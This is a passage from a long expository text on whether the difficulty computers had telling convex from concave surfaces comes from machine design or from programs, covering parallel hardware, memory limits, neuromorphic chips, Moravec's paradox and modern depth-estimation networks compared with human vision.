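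Going from 1 item to 12 added about 80 milliseconds for the first set of blocks when the target was present, and more than half a second for the pyramids.

Enns and Rensink argue that the brain is unlikely to label lines as Waltz's program did, because the labelling problem is NP-complete. That argument is weak on its own, since typical drawings can be easy to label. The skewed blocks are better evidence, because people needed more than twice as long per item for them as for the corner-on blocks. Both kinds of block have the same types of junction, so Waltz's filter would go through the same steps for each.

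Enns and Rensink propose a "quick and dirty" process. It makes one estimate of a corner's orientation from each junction, assuming that the corner is convex and its faces meet at right angles. It then compares neighbouring estimates, and the interpretation fails if they disagree. The process can work on the whole display at once because it does not search through combinations of labels.

The estimate for a Y junction requires only its angles. Suppose one edge of the corner is one unit long, and its line in the drawing lies between the angles β and γ. If d is the difference in depth between the two ends of the edge, Enns and Rensink's equations simplify to

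d² = cot β cot γ.

In the corner-on cube, all three angles are 120 degrees, so d² is 1/3 and d is about 0.58. If one angle is less than 90 degrees, as in the skewed blocks, the formula gives a negative d² for two of the edges, so the corner cannot be right-angled.

Rensink (1992) developed the idea into a fuller theory in *The Rapid Recovery of Three-Dimensional Orientation from Line Drawings*. The paper shows that a process with limited time can correctly recover much of an object's structure if it divides the work into parallel streams, each dealing with one aspect of the scene.

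Other researchers disagree about what the search results mean. In *Preattentive perception of elementary three-dimensional shapes*, Sun and Perona concluded from the briefly shown displays described earlier that people process line drawings one at a time. In *Cube search, revisited*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2015) showed that fairly simple image statistics predict how well people distinguish patches of search displays in peripheral vision, which predicts how easily they search. They studied shaded cubes, but a similar explanation might account for some of the differences between line drawings.

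Even if Enns and Rensink are right, fast search does not show that people quickly work out whether a corner is convex or concave. Their formula gives d², which is the same whether the corner points towards the viewer or away. Their model treats the corner as convex by assumption, and a computer could do the same and apply the formula in a few steps per junction.

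## Whether the design of conventional computers is to blame

People answer many questions about what they see in about half a second, although neurons are far slower than transistors. In the 1980s, several researchers concluded that the brain must compute very differently from a conventional computer, and that the conventional design is wrong for vision.

### The hundred-step argument

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, two computer scientists at the University of Rochester, developed this line of thought in 1982. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987) summarised it in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*. Applied to convexity, it runs as follows:

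1. People judge whether a surface is convex or concave within a few hundred milliseconds.
2. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, so only about 100 neural steps can follow one another in that time.
3. So few steps are enough only if a great many neurons work at once.
4. A von Neumann machine carries out its steps one at a time.
5. A von Neumann machine is therefore unsuited to the judgement.

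Feldman and colleagues call the limit the "hundred-step-rule". The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for tasks such as naming a picture, and were much less versatile than people.

The claims about the brain are sound. The faster of Verhoef's two monkeys reported "convex" or "concave" after roughly 260 milliseconds. At 5 milliseconds per step, that allows about 50 steps, including those needed to carry signals from the eye and start the eye movement. In *Cortical connections and parallel processing* (1986), Ballard noted that the fastest complex responses take only about a hundred times as long as neural processing, and concluded that the cortex must do a massive amount of computation in parallel. It has plenty of neurons for this. *Neural Networks*, an account of a scientific symposium, gives the neuroscientist Christof Koch's figures of 10 to 100 billion neurons in the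 central nervous system, each connecting with 1,000 to 10,000 others.

The limit also helps test theories of how people see shape. In Ikeuchi and Horn's program, information from an object's outline spreads inwards by one grid point per pass. If neurons did the same at 5 milliseconds per pass, one side of an object 100 points wide could not affect the other for half a second. The brain is therefore unlikely to use this procedure on a fine grid. Feldman and colleagues add that one neuron can send another only a few bits in the time available, so it cannot pass on a full description of a surface. They infer that most of the information must lie in the pattern of connections, which is why researchers call models based on this idea connectionist.

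Their main example is the Necker cube, a wire-frame drawing in which either of two corners can look nearest. When a viewer's perception of the cube flips, corners that seemed to point out of the page seem to point into it, and vice versa, in less than a second. Their model of this has 26 units and 138 links. Some units stand for the orientation of a corner, and two stand for the two ways of seeing the whole cube. Compatible units raise each other's activity and incompatible units lower it, until the network settles into one consistent interpretation.

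Feldman and colleagues consider this process conceptually different from computation on a von Neumann machine. Yet they ran it in a simulator written in C, an ordinary programming language, with a separate function call for every unit and link. Although the Necker cube network is conceived as parallel, a serial machine can run it easily. A processor that handles a billion links per second would need about 14 microseconds to update the network 100 times.

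### Von Neumann's comparison of brain and computer

The conventional computer design is named after John von Neumann, who compared its components with neurons in unfinished lectures published after his death as *The Computer & the Brain* (1958).

| | Neuron | Vacuum tube or transistor in the 1950s | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until it can respond again | about 15 milliseconds | 0.1 to 1 microsecond | machine, 10,000 to 100,000 times |
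| Volume per component | a ten-millionth of a cubic centimetre | 10 to 100 cubic centimetres | brain, 100 million to a billion times |
| Power per component | a billionth of a watt | as little as 0.1 watts | brain, 100 million to a billion times |

In the same time, neurons could perform about 10,000 times as many operations as artificial components of the same total volume or power. This figure comes from dividing the brain's advantage in size by the machine's advantage in speed. Von Neumann also expected an efficient brain to do many things at once because its parts are many, small and slow, and an efficient machine to do things mostly in sequence because its parts are fewer and faster.

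He warned against relying too heavily on the factor of 10,000, because serial and parallel work are not always interchangeable. An operation that needs another's result has to wait for it, no matter how many components are free. A machine that does parallel work in sequence also needs more memory, because it has to store its early results while it computes the rest.

The case for serial machines depended on components being bulky and using a lot of power. Transistors are now much smaller than neurons, and manufacturers can put billions of them on a chip. Von Neumann's reasoning therefore now favours parallel machines, and the industry largely builds these for this kind of work.

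### Doing parallel work on ordinary machines

A serial machine can imitate a parallel one by updating each unit in turn and storing the results until the round is complete. Whether it can do this quickly enough depends on the size of the network. Feldman and colleagues estimated that electronic components switch about a million times faster than neurons, so a serial machine could update roughly a million simple units in the time a neuron takes to respond once. That is far too slow to keep up with a whole brain, but judging whether a surface is convex or concave may require only part of one.

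Connections greatly increase the number of operations. Suppose a network has a million units with 1,000 connections each and needs 100 rounds to reach an answer. Each connection requires a multiplication and an addition per round, for a total of 200 billion operations. A processor that performs a billion operations per second would take more than three minutes.

The critics of the 1980s had a point about speed. Horn observes in *Parallel Networks for Machine Vision* that early vision requires a huge amount of computation, and that people had long expected only parallel systems to do it at acceptable speeds. In *Sensing and Perception*, Skrzypek argued that the sequential approach restricts the visual functions a computer can perform in real time. Skrzypek tested a parallel alternative by simulating it on conventional computers. One simulation, of a layer of units that respond to changes in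 brightness, took just under 30 seconds for a single image.

But computers no longer work only one step at a time. A graphics processor, or GPU, has thousands of arithmetic units that operate simultaneously. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking*, a 2026 paper, puts the speed of a current graphics card, the RTX 5090, at 210 trillion arithmetic operations per second. At that rate, the arithmetic for the million-unit network would take about one millisecond.

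### Which judgements divide into small tests

Parallel hardware helps only if the work divides into parts that can run independently. Minsky and Papert studied which geometric judgements divide in this way. They defined the order of a property as the smallest k for which a weighted sum of tests, each using at most k points, can decide whether a figure has the property. The convexity of a flat figure has an order of at most 3, because each midpoint test uses only two points and the point halfway between them.

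No fixed k, however, is enough to judge whether a figure is all in one piece on grids of every size. Minsky and Papert's proof uses a grid in which every odd row is black, so the figure is in one piece only if each even row contains at least one black square. With 10 even rows of 400 squares, some of the tests must cover 10 or more squares at once, and this number rises as the grid grows. Yet a serial machine can settle the question by tracing the figure's boundaries, using only about 40 squares of tape for a grid of a million squares. A judgement can therefore be easy for a serial machine even when it is hard to make with this kind of parallel processing.

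Even the test for convexity would be awkward for a brain. A grid of a million points has about 500 billion pairs, so a brain would need more units than it has neurons to perform every midpoint test at once. Feldman and colleagues use the same reasoning to rule out a separate unit for every line between two points on the retina. For a simple figure, a serial program could avoid most of this work by following the outline and checking that it never bends inwards, which takes a few thousand steps.

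The shortcuts for judging surfaces also divide into small tests. A program can compare the upper and lower sides of a shaded patch, or compare each point with its neighbours to find dips in brightness. These comparisons suit parallel hardware but hardly need it. If each point takes ten operations, a processor that performs a billion operations per second would process a million-point picture in 10 milliseconds.

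Parallel hardware also helps little with the hardest line drawings, where each additional two-way choice doubles the number of combinations. A million processors sharing the search could handle only 20 more such choices than one processor could in the same time.

### The memory bottleneck

Graphics processors can carry out many steps at once, but they still fetch weights and data from a separate memory. If the data arrive more slowly than the processor can use them, the processor has to wait. Engineers call this the memory bottleneck.

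The million-unit network has a billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 2 gigabytes, too much to keep beside the arithmetic units of an ordinary graphics card, so the card has to fetch them again on every round. The RTX 5090 can read 1,792 gigabytes per second, so it would need about 110 milliseconds to fetch the weights 100 times, although the arithmetic takes only one millisecond. The Jetson AGX Thor, a smaller computer for robots, reads 273 gigabytes per second and would need about 730 milliseconds. A brain, by contrast, computes in the connections themselves.

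Most image networks are less wasteful, because they apply each weight they fetch to many parts of the image. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) measures this for π0, a model that controls robots from camera images and instructions, and finds that the part that processes images performs about 321 operations for every byte it fetches. The RTX 5090 can perform about 117 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so this part would keep it fully occupied. The Thor could perform more than 900 in the time it takes to read a byte, so it would spend most of its time waiting for data. This agrees with the paper's finding that memory limits the speed of the image-processing part on the Thor but not on most other graphics processors. On all of the hardware, memory limits the speed of the part of π0 that chooses movements.

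The lunar rover researchers calculated the same effect for their own model. They estimated that one decision would take at least 108 milliseconds on the RTX 5090 and 340 on the Thor, although the Thor's arithmetic is slightly faster. The memory bottleneck can triple a robot's response time. It does not explain why programs of the 1970s and 1980s gave the wrong shape, because waiting for data delays an answer but does not change it.

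### Seeing depth on an ordinary chip

In *Which Depth Estimator for Jetson AGX Orin?*, Jiang (2026) timed current depth-measuring methods on a small computer that is common in robots and vehicles. Some use one image, and others use two cameras, much as people use two eyes. Jiang works for NODAR, a company that specialises in the two-camera approach.

| Method | Images | Time per frame (ms) | Energy per frame (joules) |
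|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-global matching, quarter resolution (explicit program) | 2 | 6.1 | 0.18 |
| Semi-global matching, full resolution (explicit program) | 2 | 101 | 3.0 |
| Light ESS (learned network) | 2 | 2.8 | 0.08 |
| ESS (learned network) | 2 | 8.6 | 0.31 |
| Learned networks at the image size they were designed for | 1 | 11.5–265 | 0.5–12 |

Depth Anything 3, one of the single-image networks, takes 33 milliseconds, about an eighth of the time the faster monkey needed to answer. The comparison somewhat favours the computer, because its time excludes the camera and any movement. But the network also estimates depth at every point, which is far more than choosing between convex and concave. Such networks are therefore not slow, though their accuracy is a separate question.

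This type of network is organised much as the hundred-step argument implies it should be. Depth Anything 3's single-image model passes the picture through 24 blocks in sequence, each with a few stages that must run in order. That makes roughly 100 to 200 steps, each with an enormous number of multiplications that the chip can divide among its processing units.

The networks' energy use is also closer to the brain's than von Neumann's comparison suggests. If a brain runs on 10 watts, as von Neumann estimated, it uses about 5 joules in half a second. The single-image networks use between 0.5 and 12 joules per frame. The brain does many other things in that half-second, so its judgement of shape surely uses much less than 5 joules. Still, a computer that recovers depth using a joule or two is hardly unsuited to the task.

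Semi-global matching is especially informative because people wrote its rules. For each point in the left image, the program compares the surrounding pattern of light and dark with patterns at up to 256 positions in the right image. It combines the match scores along horizontal and vertical lines in a way that favours smooth surfaces, then chooses the best match. It discards points where matching left to right and right to left gives different results. The program calculates depth from the shift between matched points, and a patch is convex if its middle is closer than its edges and concave if its middle is farther away.

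At quarter resolution, the program returned a depth for 88% of the points it could be scored on, with an average error of 1.18%. At a distance of 2 metres, that is an error of about 24 millimetres, so a deep bowl would still show up but a shallow dent could be missed. An explicit program on an ordinary chip can therefore recover the shape of many surfaces in about 6 milliseconds when a second view supplies the information that a single image lacks.

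### Chips that imitate neurons

Neuromorphic chips depart further from the conventional design by keeping the weights close to the units that use them, which reduces traffic to a separate memory. Their units also communicate by spikes, brief pulses that a unit sends only when its activity crosses a threshold. If the conventional design were the main obstacle, these chips should do much better at vision.

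*Towards bio-inspired visual navigation* (2026) describes a spiking network that estimates depth for a small drone, a task close to judging surface shape. The network takes input from an event camera, in which each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness changes. The drone's controller uses the resulting depth map to navigate. This shows that spiking networks can represent depth, though conventional networks can too.

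The clearest advantage of neuromorphic hardware is its lower energy use. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) compares Intel's Loihi 2 chip with a graphics processor at describing images as combinations of a few simple patterns. Loihi 2 used much less energy, not counting what the chips draw when idle, but the graphics processor was much faster.

Some of the published savings are calculated, not measured. *Toward On-Chip Training of Spiking Neural Networks for Dense Event-Based Vision* (2026) estimates that a spiking network needs 0.57 joules to work out how everything in a scene is moving, based on 24.2 billion additions at 23.6 trillionths of a joule each. The paper describes this estimate as optimistic because it uses the lowest energy per addition reported for the chip, not an average. Jiang's measurements for single-image depth networks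 start at about 0.5 joules. The tasks differ, so these figures do not show which hardware is better, but they don't suggest that energy use differs by a factor of thousands.

In experiments outside vision, the measured advantage of neuromorphic chips depends heavily on what researchers count. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), the SpiNNaker2 chip used less time and energy than conventional processors to run a network that generates movement paths. But communicating with the chip took 10 to 100 times as much energy as communicating with the conventional processors, which reduced its advantage. *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (2025) reports low energy use and short delays for Loihi 2 on a sound-recognition task. The graphics processor it was compared with spent much of its time starting tiny jobs.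 Processing many recordings together cut the graphics processor's energy per recording by a factor of up to 20, but a robot that must react to what is in front of it cannot wait to collect a batch.

Spiking networks can also be poorly suited to ordinary chips. *Benchmarking spiking neural networks across sensing modalities on edge devices* (2026) finds that they generally run slower than conventional networks on such chips because they process each input over several time steps in succession. Graphics processors narrow the gap by doing the work within each time step in parallel. Skrzypek was therefore right that function and hardware are hard to separate if the aim is efficiency, but this does not mean that conventional machines cannot do the task.

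### Skills that nobody could write down

A rival explanation is that conventional computers could have made the judgement all along, but nobody knew how to program them. Marvin Minsky wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". The philosopher Michael Polanyi had similarly written in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how. Economists now use the name Polanyi's paradox for the difficulty of automating work that people do by rules they cannot state.

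Practice may make the rules even harder to notice. According to *Perspectives in Memory Research*, people are less able to examine a skill consciously as it becomes more automatic, and fluent readers forget how long they took to learn. Someone who has seen bumps and dents since infancy can say even less about how they tell them apart.

For the shaded disc, however, the explanation is only partly right. The rule "bright at the top means a bump" can be written in one line, and Rittenhouse had the idea behind it long before computers existed. Observers could not have described their other assumptions, such as that the light comes from above and to the left, but psychologists could infer them from the pattern of answers.

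A real photograph is much harder because, before a program can apply a rule about shading, it has to determine which changes in brightness are shading and which come from paint, cast shadows or reflections. Polanyi's point applies best to this part of the task, for which Todd still knew of no adequate formal procedure in 2004. The rules that researchers wrote, such as Horn's equations, depended on someone removing these complications first.

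### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but could hardly match the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He proposed that such skills are hard to program because evolution has had about a billion years to refine perception, but perhaps less than 100,000 years to refine abstract thought. On this view, perception only feels easy because so much of the brain is specialised for it, whereas reasoning feels hard because people are new to it.

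Telling bumps from dents fits the first half of this account. Infants and chickens can both use shading, so the skill does not depend on language or education. But an old skill can still be simple, since the assumption that light comes from above could be ancient and take only one line of code.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, rejects the paradox more generally. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay on the site AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan argues that nobody has tested it. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for AI. Researchers mostly ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring how bright an image is, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. That leaves the tasks on which people and computers differ, so difficulty for one seems inversely related to difficulty for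 the other, whether or not this holds for tasks in general. Judging whether a flat figure is convex is an example of an overlooked task, since it is easy for both people and a short program.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked only in closed worlds with complete rules, such as chess or stacking blocks, and failed on open-ended problems. Reasoning may also depend on much older abilities, in which case it is not a separate, recent skill that is easy for computers.

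In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) makes the more modest claim that how hard a task is for people is at best weakly related to how hard it is for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but didn't match people at marking out the objects in a photograph until the 2010s.

In 2026, AI systems are proving major theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Computers mastered arithmetic first, then much of object recognition, and only later mathematical research. This order is awkward for Moravec's argument, because if abstract thought were simply easier for computers than perception, research mathematics should not have come after object recognition. The theorems also count against Narayanan's suggestion, made at the start of the year, that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth.

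They fit better with another of Narayanan's ideas, that AI improves fastest where it can get quick and accurate feedback. A computer can check a proof or who has won a game of chess. It can also check an estimate of surface shape if it drew the picture itself, because it has the exact depth of every point. An ordinary photograph doesn't include those depths. The availability of feedback is therefore a better predictor than evolutionary age of which parts of vision will be easy to learn.

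### Changing the program or changing the machine

The two explanations can be tested against each other by changing only the program or only the machine. Ikeuchi and Horn's program can run on the same graphics processor as a learned network. The network can produce a depth map from an ordinary photograph, but the older program still needs someone to supply the light's direction, the material's properties and the object's outline. Most of the difference therefore comes from the program rather than the machine.

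Running the older program on a faster or more brain-like machine would not close the gap. Given the wrong light direction, it would make the same errors sooner, and it would have no better basis for choosing between a bump and a dent when the image fits both. Semi-global matching also suggests that the machine's design is not to blame, since researchers could state the rules once two cameras had supplied the missing information.

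Hardware did have a large indirect effect, because it determined when people could obtain programs by training them. Narayanan notes that most of the scientific ideas behind today's learned networks existed by the 1980s, but the breakthrough in object recognition came only around 2012, after researchers began using graphics processors for AI. A network has to process a vast number of examples before it is useful. At 33 milliseconds per image, one pass through ten million images takes about four days, not counting the time to adjust the weights. On a processor a thousand times slower, the same pass would take more than ten years.

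## Neural networks that learn shape from images

Researchers were already training small networks to judge shape in the 1980s. *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (Sejnowski and Lehky, 1987) described a layered network that computes curvature from shaded images, and *Network model of shape-from-shading* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1988) presented the work in *Nature*. Lehky and Sejnowski did not give the network Horn's equations, but trained it on shaded pictures of simple curved surfaces paired with the correct curvatures. A procedure called back-propagation compared each of the network's answers with the correct one and adjusted every connection slightly to reduce the error.

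After training, units in the network's middle layer responded much like neurons in the visual cortex that researchers usually describe as detectors of edges or bars. But the network was trained on smoothly shaded surfaces, and these units helped it measure curvature. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that determining a neuron's function requires knowing both its receptive field (the pattern of light it responds to) and its projective field (the connections it makes to later neurons). Norman and Todd similarly point out in *Qualitative shape from shading* that a neuron that responds best to a dark bar between two lighter ones can also detect the dips in brightness that help people find hollows.

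### How training takes in assumptions

Even a network with a single unit can show how training can replace a written assumption. Suppose the unit receives d, the brightness of a patch's upper side minus that of its lower side. Its output is wd + b, where w is a weight and b is a constant. The correct output is +1 for a bump and −1 for a dent. For the bump in the earlier example, d is 0.53 when the light is above and −0.53 when it is below. For the matching dent, the signs are reversed.

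Both w and b start at zero. If the first training picture is a bump lit from above, the output is 0 but should be 1. The training program corrects for a small fraction of the error, say a tenth, by adding 0.1 to b and 0.1 × 0.53, or 0.053, to w. A dent lit from below has the same d but the opposite correct answer, so training on it lowers both numbers again.

If 60% of the training pictures show bumps and light comes from above in 80% of them, as in the earlier illustration of Bayes' rule, w settles near 1.10 and b near 0.13. The output is then about 0.71 for a patch that is bright at the top and −0.45 for one that is bright at the bottom. By Bayes' rule, the first patch had an 86% chance of being convex, and the average of +1 with 86% probability and −1 with 14% probability is about 0.7. The weight w now expresses the assumption that light comes from above, and b expresses the assumption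 that surfaces are convex, both learned from the training pictures.

Programmers can also code the assumption by hand. *Computational Model for Human 3D Shape Perception From a Single Specular Image* describes a program that classifies a surface as convex or concave by checking whether brightness increases upwards or downwards. The assumption in such a program stays the same until somebody edits it, whereas a network's assumptions depend on the pictures it learned from.

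If bumps and dents were equally common in the training pictures, and each was lit from above as often as from below, the unit would learn to output zero for every patch. Zero would mean a flat surface, although none of the training surfaces were flat. This kind of training penalises the square of the error, so a value midway between bump and dent gets a lower average penalty than a guess that is wrong half the time. A network that has to give one answer may therefore flatten a surface when the image is ambiguous.

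### Depth from a single photograph

Larger networks can learn many more regularities. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) cites work by Saxena and colleagues in 2006 as one of the earliest uses of machine learning to estimate depth from one image. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern tests all over an image, followed in the next decade. They learned cues such as the apparent size of familiar objects, which programmers previously had to specify.

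The training depths often come from instruments. Two widely used collections are KITTI, which pairs laser measurements with photographs taken from a car, and NYU Depth V2, which pairs depth-camera readings with indoor photographs. Kubota and Fukiage (2025) explain in *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* that some networks learn without measured depths. These networks train on video or on pairs of pictures from two cameras. The training program uses the network's estimated depths to predict one view from the other, and counts any mismatch with the actual view as an error. Once trained, the network needs only one picture to estimate depth.

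*The 3D Mirage* (2025) lists Depth Anything, ZoeDepth, MiDaS, Marigold, Depth Pro and DepthFM among the large models in the field. They work well on kinds of scenes they were not specifically trained for, but they rely heavily on statistical regularities. Jiang timed a later Depth Anything model, Depth Anything 3, in 2026.

Such regularities can mislead a network when a flat surface carries a picture of something solid. *The 3D Mirage* tests this with 468 illusions and varies how much of the surroundings is visible. Networks sometimes predict relief on nearly flat regions, and the predicted relief can change with the surroundings even though the surface is the same. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, collected about 200,000 images of nearly 3,000 scenes and found that such illusions mislead leading depth networks of every type they tried. These included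 networks that use two cameras or several views, which should in principle provide enough information to show that a painted surface is flat.

People also see a bump in a shaded disc on flat paper, so being fooled by a picture does not alone show that networks see differently from people. But a person looking at a real wall painting with both eyes can often tell that it is flat, so the failures of the two-camera networks are more serious than those of the single-image networks.

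### Networks that return both readings

Most depth networks return one surface for each image. The network in *Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion* (Han, Zickler and Nishino, 2024) can return either a bump or a dent for the same image. It uses diffusion, a method best known for generating pictures. During training, the researchers add random noise to a map of surface normals, and the network learns to remove the noise, guided by the shaded image. To interpret a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in 50 steps. Different starting noise can lead to different surfaces, so the network need not average the bump and the dent into a flat surface.

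The network works on patches of only 16 by 16 pixels. It learned from patches taken from about 8,000 computer-generated images of 400 everyday objects lit from random directions. For every patch that contained no background, Han and colleagues included both a convex and a concave version of the surface, so the training data did little to bias the network toward either.

Neighbouring patches must also fit together, and the program enforces this with hand-written rules. One is Horn and Brooks's condition that p_y must equal q_x, which ensures that the slopes belong to a real surface. Another favours surfaces whose curvature continues smoothly from one patch to the next. The program applies these rules at several image sizes, because at a single size the patches often settle into a poor arrangement with visible seams.

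Another rule is based on the assumption that a single light illuminates the scene. The program estimates the light's direction from each patch, finds the most common direction, and turns the patches whose estimates differ inside out by reversing both of their slopes. A picture of four separate shaded shapes, each of which could be a bump or a dent, has 16 possible combinations. With the lighting rule, only two remain, as they do for people, because deciding whether one shape is a bump or a dent determines the other three. The rule does not require the light to be above.

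The network produced both shapes for images that people can see in two ways. It also reproduced the crater illusion on satellite pictures of Mars. The network takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 2 to 3 gigabytes for some of the more general networks that Han and colleagues tested against it.

Those comparisons include a small, direct test of whether depth networks are biased toward overhead light. Marigold and Wonder3D, both built on the image generator Stable Diffusion, tended to produce shapes that fit overhead light. They usually produced concave surfaces for two of the ambiguous test images, whereas Depth Anything produced convex surfaces for the same two. In the earlier calculation, a viewer sees a dent in such an image only if the assumption of overhead light is stronger than the assumption of convexity. The results from Marigold and Wonder3D fit that pattern, while Depth Anything's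 suggest a stronger bias toward convexity. Liu and Todd's human observers differed from one another in much the same way.

The test used only a handful of images, however, and Han and colleagues did not rotate the shading through many angles, as psychologists do to measure the direction of light that a person assumes. Depth Anything may have output convex shapes for some reason unrelated to light. Still, the result shows that large networks can acquire different biases from their training that nobody intended.

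The later network in *Generative Perception of Shape and Material from Differential Motion* also returns both shapes, although Han, Nishino and Zickler did not add convex and concave copies to its training data. But they turned some of the lighting upside down, which probably weakened any link between brightness and the upper side of a bump. They also trained the network from scratch, because earlier work had suggested that large pretrained networks favor one interpretation too strongly.

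This network estimates colour and material as well as shape, so it can also interpret a picture as a flat, painted surface. Given a photograph of a carpet with a hole painted on it, the network output a hole on one run and a flat carpet on another. When it output a hole, it also estimated a lighter material in the middle, because it treated some of the darkness there as shading.

The network estimated surface normals more accurately when the object moved. Its average error was 16.9 degrees with three identical frames of a still object, and 11.3 degrees when the object turned slightly between frames. Both figures average the best three of ten attempts, so a single attempt would usually be less accurate. The researchers did not measure whether movement helps the network choose between convex and concave. When they tested ambiguity under movement, the network had to distinguish a shiny teapot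 from one painted to look shiny.

A network that learned from simplified pictures can still misjudge shape under realistic lighting. The 2024 network's designers ran it on some of Norman and Todd's images, which contained shadows and light from several directions. On one image, the network found the main ridge but added a false one where the brightness peaked, and it reversed the sign of curvature in the upper right quarter. The ridges and valleys that people marked on these images had an average correlation of 0.71 with the true curvature.

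Norman and Todd acknowledge that the network's designers had not built it for such images. Its training images contained no cast shadows, so its errors are weak evidence of what a network with more varied training could do. The errors do show that learning from examples does not remove the need for assumptions about light and material, since the 2024 network learned the same simplifications that Horn had written into an equation.

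### Matching objects across views

A multi-view network learns to use several pictures of a scene to predict the depth of every point and the position of each camera. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested whether such networks can match people at comparing solid shapes. Of the four networks they tried, only VGGT matched people, and they concentrated on it. VGGT is a transformer, a general type of network in which each part of the input can influence how the network processes every other part, and its designers did not build in any rules of geometry.

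VGGT also learns to estimate how reliable its depths are. Write D for the true depth at a point, D̂ for the predicted depth and c for the network's confidence. Training minimises the sum, over all points, of

c|D̂ − D| + c|∇D̂ − ∇D| − α log c,

where ∇ stands for the change in depth from a point to its neighbours and α is a fixed number. The first two terms penalise errors in depth and slope, and they count for more where confidence is high. Without the last term, the network could avoid any penalty by setting its confidence to zero everywhere.

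If e is the typical total error at a point, ce − α log c is smallest when the confidence c is α/e. With α = 1, the best confidence is 10 where the error is usually 0.1, and 2 where it is usually 0.5. Training therefore pushes the network towards low confidence wherever its depths are likely to be wrong.

Bonnen and colleagues used this confidence to test VGGT on a task it had not been trained to do. Each trial has two pictures of one object from different viewpoints and a third picture of a different object, and the task is to pick the odd one out. Some objects are familiar, such as chairs and tables, and others are abstract shapes. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials online. Each person had six practice trials, then 150 trials without feedback in which no object appeared twice, so they could not learn the objects during the test.

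For VGGT, the researchers ran the network on each pair of pictures and used its average confidence as the pair's score. Two views of the same object share many points, which should make the network's depth estimates more reliable and its confidence higher. If the pair AA′ scores 9, AB 5 and A′B 4, then B is the odd one out, because both of the lowest-scoring pairs contain it.

The researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0% and perfect performance scores 100%. The last column shows these scores converted back to the equivalent accuracy on a three-picture trial, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

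| | Rescaled accuracy | Equivalent share correct with three pictures |
|---|---|---|
| VGGT | 83.0% | 89% |
| People | 78.9% | 86% |
| DINOv2 (one image at a time) | 28.5% | 52% |

VGGT and people performed about equally well, with no statistically significant gap across 21 sets of conditions. DINOv2, a large network that learned from separate images, did far worse. VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage, which suggests that the improvement comes from what its later layers learned by comparing views. But the researchers scored DINOv2 differently, by measuring how similar its descriptions of the three pictures were, and this may explain some of the difference between the two networks.

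The other three multi-view networks also learned from several views but performed worse than people, so this kind of training may not be enough for human-level performance. VGGT's size, design or choice of training scenes may matter too.

VGGT's confidence also predicted which trials people would find hard. Bonnen and colleagues subtracted its average confidence for the two mismatched pairs from its confidence for the matching pair, then sorted the trials into 30 groups by the difference. People were right 63.0% of the time in the group with the smallest difference and 92.5% in the group with the largest. Across the groups, the correlation between the network's confidence and people's accuracy was 0.83.

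To predict reaction times, the researchers compared the three pictures at each of the 24 layers after VGGT's first stage. They recorded the earliest layer at which the correct answer appeared and then stayed the same. People took about 31 milliseconds longer for each additional layer the network needed. Their average times ranged from 3.2 to 4.2 seconds and had a correlation of 0.80 with the recorded layer.

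Both correlations compare averages over many trials, which hides most of the variation between individual trials. After the researchers controlled for the network's confidence, the correlation between solution layer and reaction time was 0.16, which was statistically significant but accounted for less than 3% of the remaining variation. Bonnen and colleagues also point out that people move their eyes between the pictures, while VGGT processes them in one pass. Some trials may be harder for any system, however it works.

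### What matching leaves open about convex and concave

The odd-one-out task is quite different from judging a bump at a glance. People needed more than three seconds per trial, whereas Sun's observers could find an upside-down cube after seeing the display for less than a tenth of a second. The task also shows two views of one object, which removes much of the ambiguity of a single shaded image.

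Neither people nor VGGT had to report which parts of an object bulge. One can match two views of a chair by finding the same corner in both, without deciding whether the corner points outwards or inwards. Bonnen and colleagues found that a middle layer of VGGT often linked a point on an object to the same part of the object in the other view. Matching requires this kind of information, which does not specify whether a surface is convex or concave.

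The score also doesn't show whether VGGT can tell convex from concave, because it uses the network's confidence in its depth estimates but not the estimates themselves. Inverting every depth map while keeping the confidences the same would not change the score.

VGGT may well be good at telling convex from concave. Its training penalises errors in both depth and slope, and a sufficiently accurate depth map shows whether the middle of a patch is nearer than its edges. A test could check its depth maps for bumps and dents, preferably using objects paired with inside-out versions of themselves. Bonnen and colleagues did not run such a test.

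### Accurate networks with unlike errors

A network can match people's accuracy and still make different mistakes. Kubota and Fukiage compared people with 69 networks that estimate depth from a single image, using 652 outdoor scenes from KITTI and 654 indoor scenes from NYU Depth V2. They chose 16 points in each picture and asked people how far each point was from the camera. After excluding unreliable participants, they had answers from about 1,500 people for each collection, averaging 18 or 19 answers per picture.

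The researchers first stretched and shifted each set of estimates to fit the true distances as closely as possible. This removed any general tendency to see a scene as too deep or too shallow. They then measured whether people and networks still erred in the same direction at the same points. A score of 1 would mean an identical pattern of errors, and 0 no relation.

People agreed closely with one another, scoring 0.94 outdoors and 0.96 indoors. Most networks' scores were positive but much lower. The networks most like people were moderately accurate, while the most accurate networks made errors more like one another's than like people's. For example, people tend to judge points low in a picture as too near, and the networks did this less consistently. Both people and networks tended to underestimate the distance of far-off points.

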